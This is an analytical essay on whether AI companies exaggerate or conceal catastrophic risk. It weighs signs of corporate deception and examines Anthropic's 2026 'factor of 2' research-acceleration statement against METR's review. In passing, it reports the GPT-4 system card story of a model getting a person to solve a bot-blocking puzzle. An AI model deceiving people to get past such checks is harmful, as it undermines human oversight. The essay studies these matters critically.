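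Others emphasise that fear can serve as advertising. Olson (2026), in *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch". Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, accuses the companies of "doom trolling" and asks them to explain and justify their products as other consumer companies do. That is good advice if the danger is imaginary, but a company that took it would be hiding any real danger.

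The most specific evidence comes from Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026). OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 described how the model got a person to solve an online puzzle meant to keep out bots. The account left out the prompts and other help that people had given the model, so the model seemed to have acted more independently than it had. The story spread widely. Quanta Magazine suggests that companies volunteer such stories because the stories are excellent advertising. Misleading omissions usually make a product look safer, but this one made it look more dangerous. The omission doesn't show why OpenAI's writers left the details out, and they may have just wanted to make the story clearer.

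### Whether fear pays

Some warnings also serve as advertisements. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had decided not to make its model Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of a "large increase in capabilities". An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute opens with this announcement and argues that talk of danger helps developers avoid regulation. A reader could equally take the announcement as a safety measure or a boast.

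But fear also puts people off AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in September that AI companies were in "full panic" about the public's dislike of AI. The month before, Willison (2026) quoted Amodei rejecting suggestions that Anthropic run a cheerful marketing campaign, because he said only real achievements, such as curing cancer, would win back trust. If the warnings were a marketing campaign aimed at the public, it was failing by then. It might still have worked on business customers, who care more about what a model can do.

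Companies can also advertise how powerful AI is without mentioning its dangers. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, grew in value from about $420 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. During that time its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told *The New Yorker* that AI was no different from a microwave oven.

The claim that talk of existential risk attracts investment has a similar problem. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, note that funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, while such talk was increasing. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both, because a product that impressed investors would also have worried people who already feared AI. They found no evidence that the worry brought in money.

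OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, a 2024 attempt to impose safety requirements on the largest models. Their opposition is some evidence that they weren't seeking regulation to burden their rivals, though they may have wanted different rules, such as a licensing system that small companies couldn't afford. The bill would mostly have burdened the companies that issue the warnings, with little effect on small competitors. Ng's claim is more plausible for open-source models, whose makers can't control what people do with them after release and so might struggle to meet any strict safety rule.

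Swoboda and colleagues examine the charge of distraction in most detail. For each supposed effect of talk about existential risk, they ask whether it exists, whether the talk caused it and whether it would draw attention from present harms. They conclude that the charge is largely unsupported. For instance, California's governor vetoed Senate Bill 1047 but signed several bills on deepfakes, whereas a politician distracted from present harms would be expected to do the reverse. They also argue that attention isn't a fixed quantity, since people who start to worry about extinction may become more interested in other dangers of AI. They accept that some trade-offs are real, because removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent a loss of control.

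One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so it isn't a neutral source. The paper also examines whether people were distracted, while Kayser-Bril's complaint is partly about what executives were trying to do, and a company can try to distract people and fail.

The study by Birhane and colleagues provides another test, though they didn't design it as one. They sorted the justifications for corporate influence in the articles they studied into 11 recurring narratives, none of which is about an AI catastrophe. The companies and their allies mostly talked about innovation, red tape and competitiveness, as industries usually do when they oppose regulation. About a third of the Reuters articles date from the months around Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, which emphasised existential risk. If companies were using the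 threat of extinction to fend off regulators, we would expect to find that argument in those articles. However, the people who read the articles for the study might not have recorded a warning as a justification, so its absence is weak evidence at best.

By September 2026, warnings were having the opposite effect from the one Kayser-Bril describes. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Within two days, several members of Congress were calling for new AI rules, and Axios reported that even Senator Ted Cruz, who strongly favours racing China on AI, said guardrails were needed. Warnings may have helped companies in 2023, when politicians responded with voluntary commitments, but may have hurt them in 2026. A company that kept issuing warnings after that would be harder to accuse of seeking an advantage.

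### What leaders said before they had products

The fear of superintelligence is older than AI companies. The mathematician Irving John Good wrote in 1965 about machines that improve their own intelligence. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) traces the modern worry to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and says the technology industry became interested later. The industry therefore didn't invent the danger to sell products, but it could still have found other people's warnings useful, much as a propagandist can use honest scientists' studies.

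Sam Altman wrote on his personal blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He had not yet co-founded OpenAI and had no AI model to sell. That June he predicted that AI would probably destroy the world, but that people would build great companies first. These remarks are good evidence that he took the danger seriously at the time. They could still have been self-interested, because OpenAI began as a non-profit devoted to safe AI, and fear could have helped it attract donors and researchers.

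Altman's later statements are more mixed. Olson quotes him saying in 2023 that "we face existential risk". In November of that year he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and a blog post he published in September 2024 named only disruption to jobs as a downside. This change would fit with him playing down the risk as OpenAI grew more valuable, but he may also have changed his mind as he watched how the models behaved. The two statements from 2023 don't contradict each other, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% can think the risk is grave and still expect humanity to survive.

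The idea that leaders become more reassuring as their companies grow richer fits Altman better than Amodei. In a 2023 podcast interview, Amodei put the chance of a catastrophe at between 10% and 25%. In October 2024 he published a 14,000-word essay on the benefits of AI, partly to answer his reputation as a pessimist. But in September 2025, when his company was worth far more, he put the chance of things going very badly at 25%, the top of his earlier range.

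The leaders of the largest technology companies have mostly dismissed the danger, with Musk the main exception. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, called the idea overhyped in 2018. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told *WIRED* in 2023 that he wasn't worried about human-level AI arriving, although his chief technology officer signed that year's statement on extinction.

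People who reject the charge of exaggeration often cite these statements, arguing that if fear were good for business, the richest companies in the industry would be spreading it. This argument is strong against the claim that the whole industry invented the danger together, but weaker against the claim that some companies exaggerate it, because companies differ in what they sell. Meta and Amazon have large existing businesses that a panic about technology could damage, while a start-up whose only product is an AI model may gain more from seeming to have built something extraordinary.

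The dismissals could be examples of playing the risk down. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg tried to persuade Musk in 2014 to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm. That is direct evidence of a motive for playing the risk down. But Zuckerberg also seems to have thought the warnings were wrong, and if so, he wasn't deceiving anyone.

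### Staff warnings and slower releases

Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and his warning drew 142 million views on X. The head of the company's alignment science team, which studies how to make models behave as intended, still works there. He agreed with Coxon that AI could kill humanity, and put the chance of this happening in the next decade at more than 10%.

Coxon gave up a salary when he resigned, so he probably meant what he said. The team leader risked embarrassing his employer, although Amodei's own public estimates reduced that risk. Their statements count against the idea that the warnings are only a story for outsiders, since the people who work on the problem every day would be the least likely to believe such a story. An anonymous employee of a leading AI company, who had spoken privately with most of the people concerned, also told a journalist that their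 fear was usually genuine.

Sincere staff can still be wrong. People who already fear AI may be more likely to seek jobs at a company known for safety research, and they then work alongside colleagues who agree with them. But they see new models before the public does, as Axios points out, so their alarm may reflect real knowledge. A company can also use its employees' sincere fears for its own purposes, even if its marketing staff don't share them.

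Withholding a model is stronger evidence that a company believes its warning than the warning itself, because withholding costs sales. A company that only wanted to sound dangerous could have issued the same warning and released Claude Mythos Preview anyway. But outsiders would need the company's sales forecasts from before the decision to know how much revenue it gave up. A company can delay a model because it lacks the computing power to run it for millions of people. It can also offer the model to selected customers at a high price, and the scarcity may make others want it more.

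In *We must pace the frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei argued for slower progress. A company gives up little by making such a call if it keeps its usual pace until everyone else agrees to slow down. A slowdown that applied to all companies would also protect whichever one was ahead. The executives who signed the 2023 letter and carried on building are a reason for caution. Still, a company might sincerely want a general slowdown but refuse to slow down alone because it thinks its rivals would overtake it. The company's response to a binding limit proposed by a government would be more informative than the call itself.

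### How one company could do both

The two arguments can both be true of the same company, as Baum pointed out in 2018. Besides spreading doubt about superintelligence, a company might express concern about it to look responsible and so avoid regulation, as polluters advertise their care for the environment. It might also praise the safety of its own designs while casting doubt on its rivals'.

What a company gains from a statement depends on who hears it and what that person has to decide.

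| Audience | Decision | What would help the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Whether to use the current model | The model seems capable and safe |
| Investors hearing a pitch | Whether to buy shares | Future models seem extremely powerful |
| Investors reading a legal filing | Whether they can sue later | The company has listed every danger |
| Regulators | Which rules to write | The company's own models seem to need no new restrictions |
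| Safety researchers | Where to work | The danger seems serious and the company seems to care about it |

A developer could therefore stress the dangers of AI in ten years and play down those of the model it released last week. It could tell researchers that AI might end civilisation and tell regulators that its own safeguards are sufficient. Each statement would help the developer with the people who hear it.

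A company could honestly warn investors about extinction and call its latest model low-risk, because it might believe that today's models are fairly safe and that much more capable ones could be catastrophic. The two statements contradict each other only if they concern the same systems over the same period. If the company told investors that its current model could plausibly cause a catastrophe this year and told a regulator that this was practically impossible, it would have misled at least one of them.

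### What a motive can prove

Developers' motive to mislead is a good reason to be more suspicious of them than of people with nothing at stake. But honest and deceptive developers have much the same motives, so knowing that a particular developer would profit from a lie doesn't help show whether it is lying. The makers of saccharin had as much reason as the tobacco companies to dispute research linking their product to cancer, and the saccharin makers turned out to be right.

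Someone who accepts both arguments may also start to treat everything a developer says as a sign of deceit, dismissing warnings as hype and reassurance as a cover-up. Axios observed that almost every version of the companies' pitch now sounds suspicious. That may be a fair description of public opinion, but counting both kinds of statement as evidence of deceit is a mistake in reasoning. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a company is deceptive, and that the company is equally likely to issue a warning or a reassurance. If a warning would raise the estimate to 30%, a reassurance has to lower it to 10%, because the two results must average to the original 20%. If both would raise it, the original estimate was too low, and the company's statement has added nothing. A critic who treats one kind of statement as evidence of deceit must therefore treat the other as some evidence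 of honesty.

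## Evidence that separates deception from honest uncertainty

Nearly every AI developer has some motive to mislead the public, so an outsider who suspects one of them needs evidence beyond motive. A sign of deception is useful only if it is more likely when a company is deceiving people than when it is honestly unsure. Judging a sign therefore requires estimating both probabilities, but most accusers give only one.

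### Signs that barely help

S. J. Green ran research at British American Tobacco in the 1960s and 1970s, while the company was hiding evidence about smoking. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, quotes his later remark that a demand for scientific proof is "usually the first reaction of the guilty". Green was well placed to know how the guilty behave, but innocent companies demand proof too, as the makers of saccharin did. Suppose 90% of deceptive companies respond to a warning by calling for more research, and so do 70% of honest ones. Someone who begins with a 20% suspicion and hears such a call should raise it only to

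(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 24%

A developer's low estimate of the risk is weak evidence of deception, since experts disagree widely and people who think a technology is safe are presumably more willing to build it. A financial motive is weak evidence too. Furman's review of *The Fight against Doubt* mentions that Paul Offit, a prominent defender of vaccine safety, has investments in the vaccine industry. If a financial interest were proof of dishonesty, we would have to dismiss him along with the tobacco companies.

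By contrast, a sign found at 80% of deceptive companies and 10% of honest ones would raise the same 20% suspicion to 67%. Deceptive companies show this sign slightly less often than they call for more research, so it is stronger evidence only because few honest companies show it. If 30% of honest companies showed it, the suspicion would rise only to 40%. An investigator should therefore look for innocent explanations as hard as for guilty ones.

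Weak signs don't add up quickly either. Three signs as weak as the call for research would raise 20% to about 35%, and only if they were independent. They usually aren't, because a company that sincerely thinks a risk is low will also think the evidence for it is thin and ask for more research.

These probabilities are invented, because nobody has counted how often honest companies do such things. They are more useful for ranking the signs than for calculating how likely a particular company is to be lying.

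### What a company knows and what it does

Public works provide a blunter example of a gap between what people know privately and what they say publicly than the best-known cases, tobacco and oil. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reports interviews with officials, planners and consultants who had worked on large British transport projects. "You will often as a planner know the real costs," one of them said. Planners kept those costs to themselves because a high figure made national funding less likely.

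The Sydney Opera House may be another case. Construction began in 1959 with a budget of 7 million Australian dollars, and the building eventually cost 102 million. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) quotes the architect's son, who said that the published budget was an eighth of the real one. If so, most of the overrun wasn't a forecasting error, because the higher figure already existed when the politicians announced the lower one. But the son isn't a neutral witness, because people had blamed his father for the overrun.

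When a developer's internal risk estimate is higher than its public one, the usual innocent explanation is that the internal figure was a worst case, a draft or one team's opinion. This is especially likely at an AI developer, where part of the safety staff's job is to imagine disasters. A careful company may even produce alarming memos more often than a careless one. A memo in which staff argue that a model could cause a catastrophe is therefore weak evidence of deception. Evidence that executives accepted the memo's conclusion and agreed to tell the public something else would be much stronger.

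Some companies also tell different stories to different audiences. When sick smokers sued, tobacco companies' lawyers often argued that everyone had known for decades that smoking was dangerous, so the smokers had chosen the risk. At the same time, the companies told the public that the danger was an open question. These positions don't contradict each other, since people can widely believe something that scientists haven't proved. Lawyers may also argue a point that their client doesn't accept. Inconsistent stories are therefore strong evidence of deception only if no honest person could hold both positions at once.

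What a company does to protect itself can be more revealing than what it says. DuPont moved women out of jobs that exposed them to C8, while it told the public about no known ill effects. Precautions can even give a rough idea of what a company believes. If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million, it is worth taking when the chance of that loss is above

$1 million / $100 million = 1%

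A company that takes this precaution probably doesn't think the chance is one in a million, but it may still honestly think the danger is unproven, or it may have acted to satisfy an insurer. Likewise, an AI developer that spends heavily on containing its models may be honestly unsure of the danger and sensibly guarding against a small chance of an enormous loss.

### How a company treats unwelcome results

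In June 1986, *The Times* of London reported a new study under the headline "passive smoking: no significant danger". Peto and Doll (1986) objected in *Passive smoking* that the study had data on only 47 married non-smokers with lung cancer. Its best estimate was that marriage to a smoker multiplied a non-smoker's risk by 1.1, but the margin of error ran from 0.5 to 2.4, so the study could not rule out either no effect or a doubling of the risk. The Tobacco Advisory Council, an industry-funded body, began using the newspaper's report within three days.

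P. N. Lee, who co-wrote the study, defended it in a letter also called *Passive smoking* (Lee, 1986). He wrote that the conclusion that any effect was "at most small" drew on all the available evidence, not just on those patients. In *Prof. Peto and Sir Richard Doll reply* (1986), his critics answered that errors could lie in either direction, but that Lee and his co-authors had mentioned only those that would exaggerate the danger. The two sides barely disagreed about the size of the effect, but they disagreed about how much proof to demand before calling it a danger. Lee and his co-authors had pooled all the published studies and found an increase in risk of about 30%, while Peto and Doll thought it was between 20% and 50%.

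A developer that demands stronger proof of bad news than of good news may be sincere. People check surprising results more carefully than expected ones, which is reasonable if they had good reasons for their expectations. Applying uneven standards is therefore better evidence of bias than of deceit.

The evidence of deception is stronger when a company designs a test that can't produce bad news. Miller, in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, describes an industry researcher who in 2001 tested maize genetically modified to produce a toxin against rootworms. After eight days, nearly all the ladybirds that had eaten it were dead. In a later experiment the researcher stopped recording after seven days and concluded that the maize was safe for ladybirds. Someone who hadn't seen the earlier result might have chosen seven days innocently, but this researcher already knew that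 nearly all the ladybirds had been dead after eight.

An AI developer could get a similar result by repeating tests only when the outcome is alarming. A model that failed a test half the time would then pass within three attempts 87.5% of the time. The developer could sincerely believe it was only checking for mistakes.

Companies can also leave unfavourable results unpublished, or avoid producing them. According to *The Policy Dystopia Model*, the Tobacco Institute decided against studying how children perceived smoking because it doubted that it would get the results it wanted. Companies also drop studies for innocent reasons, such as a poor method or a lack of money, so it helps to check whether they treat favourable results in the same way. For example, a developer might run 20 safety tests, get favourable results from ten, and publish nine of those but only three of the others. If its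 choices had nothing to do with the results, a split at least this favourable would happen about 1% of the time. The developer almost certainly selected by result, but it may have had a good reason, since the most alarming results may also be the most useful to attackers.

Some companies stop their staff from speaking. In the early 1980s, Victor DeNoble, a scientist at Philip Morris, found that rats would press a lever to give themselves nicotine. The company blocked publication and closed the laboratory in 1984, and DeNoble told Congress about the work ten years later. But almost every company forbids its staff to reveal trade secrets, so a confidentiality agreement has a likelihood ratio close to 1. An agreement that bans criticism is more suspicious, because protecting secrets doesn't require it. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign such agreements until 2024, when it dropped them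 after a public outcry. Even a ban on criticism is weak evidence about catastrophic risk, since a company may want to avoid embarrassing complaints about its managers.

### Hidden sponsorship and the effect of funding

A sponsor that hides its role in research presumably expects people to trust the research less if they know who paid for it. *A Good Personal Scientific Relationship* describes how Philip Morris planned regional teams of "independent" experts on second-hand smoke, which American lawyers would help oversee. Lee, who had defended the 1986 study, published a book on passive smoking in 1992. Law (1993), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality*, called it misleading that the book didn't mention Lee's consultancy work for the tobacco industry.

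Hiding a study's sponsor deceives readers about who paid for it, but not necessarily about the danger. A company may believe the research and fear only that critics will dismiss it unread. Authors may also fail to mention their funding because nobody asks them to.

In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero of the University of California measured how closely reviewers' conclusions about passive smoking followed their ties to industry. They searched two medical databases and a collection of conference proceedings, and found 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Of the 31 reviews by people with links to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. Only ten of the other 75 did. The odds of that conclusion were therefore 29 to 2 in the first group and 10 to 65 in the second, which gives an odds ratio of

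(29/2) / (10/65) ≈ 94

Barnes and Bero then adjusted for each review's quality, topic and year, and for whether it was peer reviewed. The odds ratio was still 88, with a 95% confidence interval from about 16 to 477. None of the other factors predicted the conclusion.

BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported this as "88 times more likely", which confuses odds with probabilities. Reviewers with industry links reached the conclusion 94% of the time, compared with 13% for the others. That makes them about seven times as likely to reach it, which is still a very large effect. The BMJ also noted that three quarters of the reviews, about 80, didn't disclose their funding. Only 31 reviews were by people with industry links, so most of the reviews that didn't disclose their funding were by people without such links.

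Researchers have found similar differences elsewhere. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* cites an analysis of 94 publications on e-cigarettes, in which 95.1% of studies without financial conflicts of interest found potential harm, compared with 7.7% of those funded by the tobacco industry. In research on low doses of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, 90% of government-funded studies linked it to harmful effects, but none of the industry-funded studies did. Some of the industry-funded studies used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen, the hormone that bisphenol A mimics.

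None of these comparisons shows that anyone lied. A company can fund researchers who already agree with it, as the makers of heart drugs did, or fund sound research on a question whose answer can't hurt it, as Coca-Cola did. But a conclusion carries little information if people with the same sponsor nearly always reach it. Among reviewers with links to the tobacco industry, the two who concluded that passive smoking was harmful deserved more attention than the 29 who didn't.

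### Errors that all fall on the same side

Honest errors should fall on both sides of the truth. If a company's estimates of danger are as likely to be too high as too low, the chance that at least nine out of ten will be too low is

(10 + 1) / 2^10 = 11/1,024 ≈ 1.1%

Of the 1,024 equally likely patterns, ten contain exactly nine understatements and one contains ten. A company that exaggerated the danger would produce mostly overstatements, so the test can detect exaggeration too.

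Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, applied this test to 258 transport projects worth $90 billion. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of them, and the average overrun was 28%. If errors had been equally likely in both directions, about 129 projects would have gone over budget, and the chance of reaching the actual figure of about 222 would have been practically zero. They concluded that lying was the best explanation, though they accepted that they hadn't conclusively proved it.

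The calculation assumes the errors are independent. If a developer makes ten estimates with the same faulty method, one mistake can push all of them in the same direction. Some quantities can also exceed an estimate by much more than they can fall below it. A tunnel can cost three times its budget but can't cost less than nothing, so a planner who honestly reports the most likely cost will underestimate more often than not.

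Sincere optimism is a more serious problem for the test, because it produces the same pattern as lying. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo describe an experiment in which psychology students predicted when they would finish their theses. The students took 55 days on average, 22 more than they had predicted, and about 70% finished later than predicted, although they had little reason to deceive anyone. People planning a project tend to concentrate on its details and forget how often similar projects have run late.

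The test reveals little about intent. Suppose that of 100 companies, 20 are deceptive, 20 are sincerely too optimistic and 60 are unbiased. If the deceptive and optimistic companies each understate the danger 90% of the time, about 74% of each group will understate it on at least nine of ten occasions. That is about 15 deceptive companies and 15 optimistic ones, compared with fewer than one unbiased company. A company that shows this pattern is therefore almost certainly biased, but it is as likely to be sincere as deceptive.

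Flyvbjerg's later work gives more weight to sincere mistakes. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) still describes deliberate distortion as the main bias to expect in large, politically important projects, but says that psychological bias is probably present too. In some projects, the interviews with planners make deception the more likely explanation because they include admissions that someone knew the real costs, whereas a list of overruns is not evidence of what anyone knew.

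Scientists can also err in one direction without a commercial motive. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" because their profession values restraint and scepticism. Scientific American describes a 2009 review of hundreds of papers, which identified several areas where scientists had underestimated climate change and none where they had overestimated it. But in Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, the climate researcher Alexis Berg points out that temperatures have risen about as fast as scientists projected, although some effects, such as melting ice, have come sooner. Still, one-sided errors alone don't prove deceit, because they can also come from a fear of sounding alarmist.

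Honest forecasters should improve with experience. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl found no improvement in cost estimates over about 70 years, which they took as further evidence of lying. Tobacco companies called the link with cancer an open question for more than 40 years while the evidence in their own files grew. Keeping the same public position despite new internal evidence is a fairly strong sign of deception if that evidence points clearly one way, but a much weaker sign if the evidence is mixed, as it was on CFCs in the early 1980s.

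Nobody can yet check an AI developer's forecasts of catastrophe, which rules out testing whether the errors in them lean in one direction. But outsiders can check its predictions of when its models will gain a dangerous ability or how long a safeguard will resist attack, and count how many of the errors made its products look safer.

### Whether outsiders can identify illegitimate doubt

Since motives are so hard to prove, some philosophers have tried to identify harmful doubt without them. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, accept that some climate sceptics sincerely believe what they say. They argue that dissent from a scientific hypothesis is likely to hold back knowledge if it meets four conditions:

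1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences.
2. The dissenting research breaks established scientific standards.
3. The research protects producers from the cost of a false alarm by exposing the public to the cost of a missed danger.
4. These two costs fall largely on different people.

The industry studies of bisphenol A illustrate these conditions. Manufacturers would lose money if scientists wrongly judged the chemical harmful, while the public would suffer if scientists wrongly judged it safe. Experts convened by the US National Toxicology Program had advised choosing animals that respond to the type of substance under test. The industry's researchers broke that standard by using rats insensitive to such substances, which shifted the risk of error onto the public.

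Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann think no such list can reliably separate harmful dissent from useful dissent. Miller reports their point that people who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or who question the safety of vaccines, are hurting drug companies rather than protecting them. Their dissent therefore fails the third condition, although it is clearly harmful. Biddle and Leuschner claimed only that their conditions are sufficient, so these examples don't refute them, but a test that misses such obvious cases is less useful.

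A deeper objection to the second condition is that scientists often disagree about whether someone has broken a standard. Biddle and Leuschner accuse two critics of a famous graph of past temperatures of throwing out real data as if it were noise. De Melo-Martín and Intemann reply that the two sides may disagree about what counts as noise. In *Are there limits to scientists' obligations to seek and engage dissenters?*, Intemann and de Melo-Martín (2014) also reject judging dissenters by whether they respond to criticism. De Melo-Martín adds that proof of the tobacco industry's motives emerged long after the damage, too late to prevent it.

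Others have tried to repair the conditions. Miller would let scientists set their standards of evidence anywhere within a reasonable range, which might include accepting a 4.6% or 6% chance of a false alarm but would exclude accepting 45%. Miller would also bar researchers from knowingly designing a test to exclude a result, which rules out the seven-day ladybird experiment. Paetkau (2024), in *Inductive risk and epistemically detrimental dissent in policy-relevant science*, proposes treating the four conditions as matters of degree and weighing them together. *On Epistemically Detrimental Dissent* (2016) emphasises skewed research and effective publicity, and treats hidden agendas as neither necessary nor sufficient.

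These repairs help to identify bad research but not liars, because a sincere person can meet all the conditions. They are also harder to apply to AI than to toxicology, because there are few established standards for measuring catastrophic risk and a developer can choose a favourable method without breaking any rule.

Specifying what the criteria are for resolves part of the dispute. De Melo-Martín accepts that an unreliable criterion can be good enough to select research for closer scrutiny, since scientists are supposed to scrutinise research anyway. A criterion used to ban or ignore research must be far more reliable. So should one used to call someone a liar, because the accusation can ruin an honest person's reputation.

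Even a fairly good test for dishonesty would produce many false accusations. If ten of 100 people who publicly doubt a danger are dishonest, a test that catches 80% of the dishonest ones and wrongly flags 20% of the sincere ones would flag eight dishonest people and 18 sincere ones. So 69% of the people it flagged would be sincere. In AI, those wrongly accused could include both people who think the risk is negligible and people who think extinction is likely, since both groups disagree with most experts.

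Demands for evidence can also be used to attack people. In 2005, Joe Barton, a US congressman who supported the fossil fuel industry, sent letters to the climate scientist Michael Mann demanding his funding sources, computer code and research history. Such records might expose a dishonest company, but here the demand mostly took up an honest scientist's time and forced him to hire lawyers.

Unfounded suspicion can do far more damage than that. South Africa's president Thabo Mbeki distrusted mainstream AIDS researchers, partly because he suspected them of racism, and turned to scientists who denied that HIV caused the disease. Furman puts the avoidable deaths that followed at 330,000. Wrongly accusing honest experts of deceit can therefore harm the public, as can failing to catch dishonest ones.

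### The signs side by side

The weights below are rough judgements of how much each sign should raise suspicion of deliberate deception. Some signs are strong evidence of bias without showing much about whether anyone intended to deceive.

| Sign | Weight | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling for more research | Very low | Nothing by itself | Honest companies do it too |
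| Giving a low risk estimate | Very low | Error, if the estimate proves wrong | Experts disagree widely |
| Having a motive | Very low | A reason to look for bias | Honest companies have the same motive |
| Private-public gap | High | Knowledge, and intent if executives chose the public version | The internal figure may be a worst case or one team's opinion |
| Different stories for different audiences | Moderate to high | Knowledge, if no honest person could hold both positions | The statements may concern different systems or periods |
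| Planning for a risk while denying it | Moderate | Knowledge that the risk is worth guarding against | Cheap precautions make sense against unlikely dangers |
| Stricter proof for bad news than for good | Low to moderate | Bias | There may be good reasons to doubt the bad news |
| Unpublished unfavourable results | Moderate | Knowledge of the results, and bias in selecting them | The results may be flawed or useful to attackers |
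| Hidden sponsorship | Moderate | Intent to hide who paid | The sponsor may believe the research, or disclosure may not be customary |
| Conclusions that follow the funding | Low | Bias | The sponsor may have chosen researchers who already agreed |
| Silencing of staff | Low to moderate | Intent to control information | The company may be protecting trade secrets or its image |
| Public position that ignores new internal evidence | Moderate to high | Bias, or knowledge if executives saw the evidence | The new evidence may be mixed |
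| Errors nearly all on one side | Low | Bias | Sincere optimism or a shared faulty method gives the same pattern |

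## Two disputed cases from 2026: Anthropic's risk report and OpenAI's safety assurances

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave the public reassurances that critics later called misleading. METR, the non-profit that tests frontier models, has read Anthropic's private version of the disputed statement, so outsiders know roughly what the company believed. The argument is about why it published something different. The state of California has made more serious allegations against OpenAI but hasn't yet had to prove them.

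### Anthropic's "factor of 2"

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report on the models it had built by 15 July. One section dealt with AI that speeds up AI research, which could start a cycle in which each generation of models arrives sooner than the last, leaving less time to find dangers and prepare for them. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, quotes Anthropic's public statement that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) told investors that the company did not yet believe its work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

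A factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the version of the policy in force since July. Anthropic crosses the threshold if it sees, or expects to see, its models improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also plausibly be the cause, rather than faster growth in computing power or other resources. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its investigation of Anthropic.

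Doubling the pace of AI progress would take much more than twice the research labour. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better algorithms. If each supplies one unit of progress a year, and computing power keeps growing at the same rate, doubling the total from two units to four means algorithms must improve three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so tripling the output with the same computing power takes nine times (3²) the labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times the labour, rising to perhaps ten as researchers use up the easy ideas.

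Some readers may therefore have misunderstood even an accurate sentence. Brinsa reports that in informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that its most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. But a company whose staff feel 12 times as fast can truthfully say that its progress hasn't doubled. Anyone who took "research" to mean the researchers' own work would then have badly underestimated the change.

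### What the private version added

METR had staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and Anthropic gave them the private version of the risk report. According to Brinsa, a consultant who compared the two versions after METR published its findings, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied progress at 1.97 times the earlier rate. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

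At 1.97 times the old rate, a company makes what used to be a year's progress in about 185 days, compared with about 183 days at twice the rate and 281 days at 1.3 times. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is true of both 1.97 and 1.3, so people who saw only the public version couldn't tell whether Anthropic was close to its threshold or far from it.

Some well-informed people guessed much too low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, and that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial one. The August wording doesn't fully explain these low guesses. In late September, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and Mowshowitz, who follows these documents closely, wasn't surprised by METR's findings.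 Still, "at least 1.5" was also a modest description of a speed-up that Anthropic had privately put at almost 2 in August.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it "plausible" that the models had already crossed what it called the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true, since an early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger is high. Anthropic had also used the word "plausible" in private, so METR's judgement matched Anthropic's private judgement better than its public one.

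On the same day, METR published a separate assessment of how fast Anthropic's models were improving by October. Most of the team thought that, on tasks with clear specifications, the models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that a multiple of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised METR. Scores on an index that combines many benchmarks had risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

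These results show that any such measurement is too rough for a company whose indicator read 1.97 to have known whether the true value was above or below 2. They don't show that the August statement was false, because they cover models newer than those of July.

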